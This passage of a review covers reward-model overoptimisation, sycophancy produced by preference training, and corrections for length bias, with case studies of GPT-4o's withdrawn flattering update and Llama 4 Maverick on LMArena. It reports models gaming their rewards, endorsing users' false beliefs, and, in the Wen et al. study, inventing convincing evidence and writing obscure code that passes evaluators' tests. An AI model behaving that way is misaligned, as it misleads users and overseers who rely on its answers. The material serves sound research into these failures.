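A moderately longer answer may be better, but at some point the extra words stop helping. To find where further optimisation becomes harmful, researchers need to measure true quality many times during training, and asking people each time would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons for training and testing smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

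The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(a - b \log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

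Random errors in the reward model can't cause this fall by themselves. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of every point gained in score is real improvement, however strong the optimisation. True quality falls only if the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in that data.

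The same rise and fall occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained models on the Reddit summaries with seven values of β and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. With small values of β, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1 billion parameter model declined almost at once. A 6.9 billion parameter model declined little or not at all when trained with a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

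Gao and colleagues' curves show only the damage from copying the gold model imperfectly, not any damage from the tastes of human raters. If the gold model rewarded useless length, a policy that padded its answers would seem to improve. They name this as the main limitation of their work. A real policy can get worse by a user's standards while its score rises on every available reward model.

### When training makes a model agree more

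Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance formula to answers given to users who hold a false belief, where each answer either endorses the belief or corrects it. Training makes endorsement more common on a prompt exactly when $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average for endorsing answers than for correcting ones. If optimisation is weak, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough.

The two comparisons can disagree, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose half of the starting model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half endorse the belief. Nine in ten of those score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Endorsing answers average only 0.3, so a reward model seems to favour correction. The best policy depends on β:

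| β | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

A developer who tested only a lightly trained model would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. The effect also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if that model already reliably gives correct answers. If only 1% of its answers had endorsed the belief, training at β = 0.5 would have raised this to just 5%.

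The average scores depend on how raters vote when one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, endorsing answers get the higher average score exactly when their average log-odds of winning these pairs are positive. Winning most of the votes doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an endorsing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% in the tenth because the belief is dangerous. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would make endorsement a little less common.

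To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

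They then ran best-of-n on answers from a different model. As n grew, endorsement became more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. Average scores therefore predicted the direction of the change. This is hardly surprising, since best-of-n always picks the answer the reward model scores highest, but the highest-scoring answers could have followed a different pattern from the average.

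A PPO-trained model also endorsed false beliefs more often than its starting model across the full set of prompts, although answers that corrected the false belief had scored higher on most of those prompts. Large increases in endorsement on a minority of prompts could outweigh small decreases on the rest. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact best policy, so it predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size.

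Shapira and colleagues also suggest that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may know the belief is false. They didn't test this, but it could affect data from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions.

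### Answers that mislead evaluators

Optimisation might also make a model's mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

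People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the story and three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
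|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The headline increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming are differences in percentage points, taken from the first and last rows. In all three settings, people approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

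The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model produced code that was hard to follow but passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

Two choices in the training code cast doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions for them and judged that about 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input. The model usually couldn't find the right answer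 and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to raise the score. The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems.

The three critics reran the reading task with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy didn't. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about chance to above 70%.

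When the critics cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from using the full stories. The new model or the new instructions explain why accuracy stopped falling.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They also said that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people. The critics answered that the paper doesn't mention these choices and that developers would normally treat them as bugs. They did accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

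Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and it wasn't the one that gave the 24.1-point increase. They did no human study, and nobody has measured how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. The original measurements still describe the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They are good evidence of what optimisation does when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but they don't reliably indicate how large the effect is in a well-built system.

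### Strength of optimisation and quality of the reward

A bias grows less when the reward measures quality well, because the policy then moves mostly towards quality. In the earlier example, one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.1 to the score. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra true quality now adds 1.0, and that quality and length are independent and normally distributed. Training at β = 0.5 then raises quality by 2 standard deviations and length by only 0.2. If the reward measured only length, it would take β = 0.05 to move the policy as far, and the whole shift of 2 standard deviations would be in length.

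The reward with both terms gives no such protection if the developer leaves β at 0.05. Length would again rise by 2 standard deviations, because that shift depends only on β and the reward for length. Quality would have to rise by 20 standard deviations, which is impossible in practice, so a real policy would run out of better answers while the reward still favoured longer ones.

In the experiments with the gold model, larger reward models gave a higher peak in true quality. Larger policies started with higher quality and gained less, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance from their starting point. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but gave no higher gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

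More comparisons allow stronger optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the starting model's answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches $\log(pM)$, because beyond that the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy further.

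They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label them in place of human raters. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

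Length growth is the result most sensitive to optimisation strength, since both DPO and PPO produced shorter answers with a stronger penalty. For sycophancy, endorsement can rise only if the reward favours it, and β can then determine whether it does. The misleading answers on the reading task depended mainly on a reward that didn't distinguish true answers from false ones, since accuracy improved when the reward was based on the full story.

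## Deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and Meta took second place on the best-known public leaderboard with an unreleased chatbot. Both companies had tuned a model towards what people liked, but they changed several things at once, so these cases provide much weaker evidence about causes than the controlled experiments do.

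### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

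In the reinforcement-learning stage of such updates, OpenAI combines weighted reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

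A calculation shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in half of its answers before reinforcement learning, and the reward scores endorsing the mistake 0.5 points below correcting it. At β = 0.1, the best policy endorses the mistake 0.7% of the time. Now suppose three changes each raise the relative score of endorsement by 0.2 points. Any one change raises the rate to 5%, which testers could easily miss. All three together raise it to 73%, because endorsement now scores 0.1 points higher than correction.

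OpenAI calls its account of the cause an early assessment. It says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes. To do that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and count how often each version flattered people. Neither account reports such a test. The case is still good evidence that sycophancy can get through a large company's checks and reach very many people.

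### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update on collections of test prompts, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The model did well on the test prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

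That result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. Thumbs ratings therefore helped both to train the model and to judge it. If people press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this circularity in 2019.

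Some of the staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good numbers and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. This case alone doesn't show that testers' impressions should usually outweigh the numbers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it describes the testers' misgivings about only this one. If they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, their warning was less informative than it seems in hindsight.

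OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability even when A/B tests look good, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it didn't say it would stop training on thumbs data. Long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it won't help when a user never finds out that an answer was wrong.

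### Rating one answer and comparing two

A thumbs-up differs from a paid rater's comparison in more than the number of answers. Votes on LMArena, the site previously called Chatbot Arena, share features with both:

| | Paid rater | ChatGPT user pressing a button | LMArena voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose question | Usually someone else's | Their own | Their own |
| Answers seen | Two or more | One | Two |
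| Instructions on what to value | Usually | No | No |
| Who takes part | People hired for the task | Anyone who chooses to click | Anyone who chooses to vote |
| Knows which model is answering | Usually not | Usually | Only after voting |

Suppose a user writes, "I boil my eggs for 20 minutes to be safe. Is that right?" and the model replies, "Yes, it's great that you're so careful." The user sees no other answer, has no reason to doubt this one and has just been complimented. A paid rater might see the same reply next to one explaining that ten minutes is enough and that twenty makes the yolk dry and crumbly. The second answer helps the rater judge the first, and the rater isn't the person being complimented.

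Comparisons also cancel out a person's mood, just as they cancel out a rater's strictness. A user who asks for holiday ideas may press thumbs-up more often than one who asks about a tax penalty, whatever the model writes. Anyone fitting a model to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the user's mood.

Users have some advantages over paid raters. They know what they meant by the question, and they can often test the answer, for example by running the code or following the recipe. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Thumbs ratings should therefore be good for finding failures that users can see, but poor for finding errors they don't notice.

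Li and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters also favor answers that agree with them, so showing users a second answer doesn't remove this preference. This may be because the voters judge answers to their own questions, as Shapira and colleagues suggested. Researchers could separate the effect of seeing a second answer from the effect of having asked the question by showing the same answers singly and in pairs, both to the people who asked the questions and to people who didn't.

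### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which placed that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable version was a different model. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison admitted that he had missed the distinction at first.

LMArena then also tested the released version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd on 12 April. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

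The Decoder gives no word counts for the two versions. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 4 Maverick* describes the released model as fairly concise because it wrote 5.1 million tokens in the firm's tests, a low total for a model of its kind. But those tests measure ability on set tasks, where a model might write differently than in conversation. Anyone could measure the gap between the two versions by giving the released model the published prompts and comparing answer lengths.

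Length and formatting probably account for only part of the difference in rank. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for them, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Its rank also dropped in a later analysis that adjusted for emojis and positive tone. In that analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The rest of the gap could come from habits that nobody measured, or from better answers. Many models also had nearly the same score, so the ranks exaggerate small differences between them.

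Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, gives an example of what the tuning could do. When asked what time it was, the experimental Maverick produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering the question. Surge AI also re-judged 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a high rate compared with the 37% or so at which Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with their crowdworkers. But Surge has a commercial interest in finding unpaid voters unreliable, and its own staff's opinions aren't necessarily correct.

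Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard. He said the released version had no such tuning. This is the best evidence that the tuning caused the difference, although Zuckerberg had a reason to play down the released model's low rank. He didn't describe the method. Meta could have used comparisons, a different reward model or new demonstrations, so we don't know which kind of training produced the long, cheerful answers.

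Meta had labelled the version as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also updated its policies. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

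Voters' tastes don't seem to have changed much after the affair. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to late July 2025, found that the weights for style had stayed fairly stable. About 70% of these votes were the first in a session, so most were cast before the voter had seen which models wrote the answers in an earlier round.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

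Maverick led to a wider dispute about how developers used the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score, which is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

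Choosing the best of many versions raises a score partly through luck. A model's score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several estimates is probably too high. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of a score is about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{3000 \times 0.25}} \approx 6 \text{ points}.$$

The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or 14 points. Its predicted chance of beating an equal model would then be 52% instead of 50%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

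Singh and colleagues had estimated a much larger gain by simulation. In one passage they put it at about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times what luck alone produces after 3,000 votes. If the versions are identical, LMArena's estimate is much more accurate.

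In a real test, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the chance difference. LMArena says this benefit disappears as new votes arrive after release. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would keep every tested version's score public.

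New votes don't remove the advantage if the versions really differ in how much voters like them. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. If the true scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average, enough to win 56% of contests against an average version. LMArena welcomes this kind of gain, calling optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing" in a statement quoted by The Decoder.

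Whether choosing the version that voters prefer is good depends on why they prefer it. If its answers are more useful, both the developer and the public benefit. But if voters favour emojis or answers that agree with them, choosing among 27 versions also selects for those traits, even if nobody trains a model on the votes. LMArena's complaint about Maverick concerned disclosure, and in its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena treats voters' preferences as the right target. A developer who thinks those preferences are partly biased would have to reject that target.

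The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with those on the live site, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts.

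LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

### Length and tone in ChatGPT since the withdrawal

OpenAI now presents shorter answers as an improvement. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the company's May announcement of a new default ChatGPT model, promises less "verbosity and overformatting" and fewer "gratuitous emojis", while keeping the model's warmth. OpenAI doesn't explain how it changed the training to achieve this.

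eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* reported that the model uses roughly 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines. These widely repeated figures come from a single pair of answers in OpenAI's announcement, about how to quieten a talkative colleague, so they don't measure how answers changed in general. OpenAI concedes that the older model's longer answer was more complete, but considers it too elaborate for a casual question. Comparing the length of both models' answers and the number of facts in them over many prompts would show whether answers generally became shorter and how much information they lost.

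In another example from the announcement, a user shows the model some algebra that contains a mistake and asks whether it looks okay. Both the old and new models first agree that it is correct, then reverse that judgment partway through the answer. OpenAI prefers the new model's answer because it goes on to find the error and solve the equation. The initial agreement could be an ordinary mistake rather than flattery, but a user who reads only the first line of either answer would be misled.

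OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone. In June 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make it "more fun to talk to" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*). Even subtle changes in a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

With settings, developers don't have to choose one tone for everyone. ChatGPT has had five controls for how it talks to users since December 2025, though Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened them. Such controls suit preferences that users know they have, such as for short answers. They are less useful against sycophancy, because someone who enjoys agreement has little reason to reduce it.

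OpenAI has become more explicit about its aims on flattery. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that the company was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when there is good reason to. OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The spec already discouraged sycophancy in 2025, when the flattering GPT-4o passed its tests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

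Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has become less sycophantic. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* quotes complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested it had improved. Five conversations are too few to settle the question. OpenAI could settle it by running the same sycophancy test on the withdrawn GPT-4o and each later model, and publishing the results.

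## Trials of corrections, and what each gives up

Developers can correct a bias when they collect comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy or evaluate the result. Correcting it during collection requires new human judgements, which are expensive. Later corrections are cheaper, but developers have to assume how much of the raters' preference for a property was a bias, because they can't determine this from the comparisons. Most published corrections target length.

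### Collecting different judgements

Instead of asking raters which answer is better, developers can ask them to compare accuracy, clarity and suitability of length separately, then decide how much each quality should count. This takes more time per pair and only works if raters can keep the qualities apart. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges that also collected human judgements, people judging Hindi answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. The longer answers may well have been more relevant, but people chose them so often that the votes provide little evidence for separating relevance from length. Wu and Aji had a similar problem with crowd workers, whose separate marks for accuracy barely distinguished short correct answers from short wrong ones.

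Another option is to show raters only pairs of answers that are about equally long, so that length can't influence their choices. This discards a lot of data. If a developer sorts answers by length into five groups with the same number of answers, and the lengths of the two answers in a pair are unrelated, only one pair in five has both answers in the same group.

Length-matched pairs also can't teach a reward model to ignore length. Suppose both answers in every pair have 50 words. A reward model could add 0.01 points per word without changing any of its predictions, because both scores would rise by 0.5. Training on these pairs wouldn't penalize this, and the policy could later exploit it by writing 500 words. The reward model also needs pairs that differ in length but have the same content.

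Hiring expert raters helps catch errors but does less to correct length bias. Wu and Aji's experts favoured long correct answers over short ones about as strongly as the crowd did. Developers can also overrule votes they consider wrong, as Movva and colleagues did with harmful requests.

### Counterfactual pairs for the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some biases by training reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted property. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, developed a more elaborate form of this method for length. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 altered versions of answers from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Some kept an answer's meaning and changed its length, while others kept its length and changed its content.

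They first used these versions to find pairs in which length decided the score. Suppose a reward model prefers a padded answer whose only content is "Ten minutes" to a short one that covers soft and hard yolks. If the padded answer loses once the padding is removed, its content can't be why it won. The researchers called a pair length-biased when more than half of such changes reversed the reward model's choice, which happened in 47% of pairs.

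For each biased pair, they then trained the reward model to prefer the answer it had scored higher at equal length. They also trained it to prefer original answers to versions of the same length with worse content. The training set had about 412,000 pairs, and no person judged any of them for this purpose. The corrected labels came from the reward model itself, so training reinforced any errors in how it scored content.

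The table compares the original 3-billion-parameter reward model with the corrected one. Random choices would score 50% on every row.

| Test | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Harder chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes for a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

All five of the corrected model's results are close to chance, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 23 percentage points. Kim and colleagues describe the model as more balanced, but the correction seems to have removed its preference for length and left it with little ability to judge quality.

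The method looks much better when judged by the policies trained on these reward models. When a language model compared their answers with Llama 2's, the policy trained on the corrected reward won 32.6% of the time and the one trained on the original reward won 28.5%. The first policy's answers were also about 45% shorter. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-chance accuracy, unless accuracy on stored pairs is a poor predictor of how a reward model will work in training.

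### Separating length from the score

ODIN, a method published by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024, trains a reward model to predict raters' choices from the sum of two outputs. Training pushes one output to follow response length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their own 3-billion-parameter model. It agreed with 46.3% of the votes for a much shorter answer, compared with 24.9% for the original reward model. It also halved the length of the policy's answers, but the policy's win rate fell from 28.5% to 11.3%. ODIN's inventors had used a different and larger model, so their version may work better.

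A reward model can also be corrected after training, without changing the network. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang, Qiu and colleagues estimate the typical score at each length by fitting a smooth curve to scored answers. They subtract the curve's value from each score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(|y|),$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $f$ is the curve. FiMi-RM, a 2026 method, also fits a curve relating length to reward.

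Lamparth and colleagues tested the 2025 correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to all the requests, while best-of-n chooses among answers to a single request. Within single requests, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer solutions after the correction.

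Subtracting a curve fitted across many questions can create a length bias that wasn't there. Suppose complex questions get longer answers and higher scores, but length makes no difference among answers to the same question. The fitted curve still rises with length, so subtracting it makes the reward model favour the shortest answer to every question. The rise may have had no meaning, because votes don't determine how scores for different questions compare. After the correction, two of the reward models chose worse answers on AlpacaEval, two chose better ones, and one lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics.

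Most of these methods, like Fein and colleagues' edit for padding, correct one bias that the developer names in advance. BIASREDUCER, by Liu and colleagues, can correct several. It learns how the reward model represents properties such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and prepares an edit for each. Each edit is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. For a new collection of answers, the method checks which properties influence the scores most and applies the edits for those properties.

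The edits raised reward models' average agreement with Chatbot Arena voters from 32.8% to about 51% in cases where the voters had rejected a longer, more formatted answer. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on one edited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers less wordy, less sycophantic and similar in quality. This is better evidence than a reward-model benchmark alone, though it comes from an AI judge and only one edited model.

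### Correcting the policy's training

The most direct way to discourage long answers is to charge for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

where λ is the price of 100 tokens. Developers choose λ themselves, so they can make answers as short as they like, but the formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail.

Park and colleagues put a similar penalty into DPO. In ordinary DPO, the score $s(x,y)$ has to explain the rater's whole preference. Their version allows length to explain part of it:

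$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen answer is 30 tokens longer than the rejected one and α is 0.01. Length then accounts for 0.3 points of the reward gap between them, and the policy learns less from the pair. If the chosen answer is 30 tokens shorter, the policy learns more, because the rater chose it even though it was shorter. Lamparth and colleagues note that perfect training would give the same policy as subtracting α points per token from the reward.

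But the developer has to choose α, and the right value depends on how biased the raters are. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, estimates this bias from the votes. It gives each rater a bias towards answers with a named property, such as being much longer than the alternative, and fits these biases along with the policy. On MultiPref's real votes, it removed about half of the lengthening that ordinary DPO caused, without lowering the judged quality of the answers.

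They also tested how much of a known bias the method removes by having simulated raters favour answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind from 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that increase. Each signature suggested both a gender and an ethnicity, and the raters were biased on both. When the researchers corrected only one bias, the policy kept the other and part of the corrected one.

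### Adjusting the evaluation for length

Developers can also leave training alone and stop rewarding length when they compare finished models. AlpacaEval has a language model judge each model's answers to 805 requests against those of a reference model. This judge favours long answers, so a model can climb the ranking by writing more. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit this formula to the judge's choices between model $m$ and reference model $b$:

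$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The θ terms are the two models' general quality. $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between their answers to request $x$, divided by its standard deviation over all requests, and φ is its weight. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 1,000 matters less than going from none to 500. The last term allows for some requests being harder than others ($\gamma_x$) and for models coping differently with difficulty (ψ). To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average the remaining probability over all the requests:

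$$100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

The calculation works like Arena's adjustment for style, and it can turn a win into a loss. If φ is 0.8 and a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's, a 60% win rate falls to 45% after the adjustment.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, this adjustment lowered the win rate of the policy trained on the original reward from 28.5% to 19.0% and raised that of the corrected policy from 32.6% to 37.2%. Most of the gap between the adjusted win rates therefore comes from the adjustment. The corrected policy already won slightly more often before the adjustment, which is stronger evidence in its favor than the adjusted figures.

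The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters seem to like long answers too, so the AI judge must have favoured length even more than they did. The adjustment can also overcorrect, as Arena's can.

### Questions that deserve long answers

A correction that treats every extra word alike can damage an unbiased reward model. Suppose 30 extra words improve answers to cooking questions by 0.4 points and make no difference for yes-or-no questions, and a reward model scores both correctly. If a developer has equal numbers of both questions, the average effect of the extra words is 0.2 points. Subtracting this average halves the reward for useful detail in a recipe and deducts 0.2 points from a yes-or-no answer for harmless extra words.

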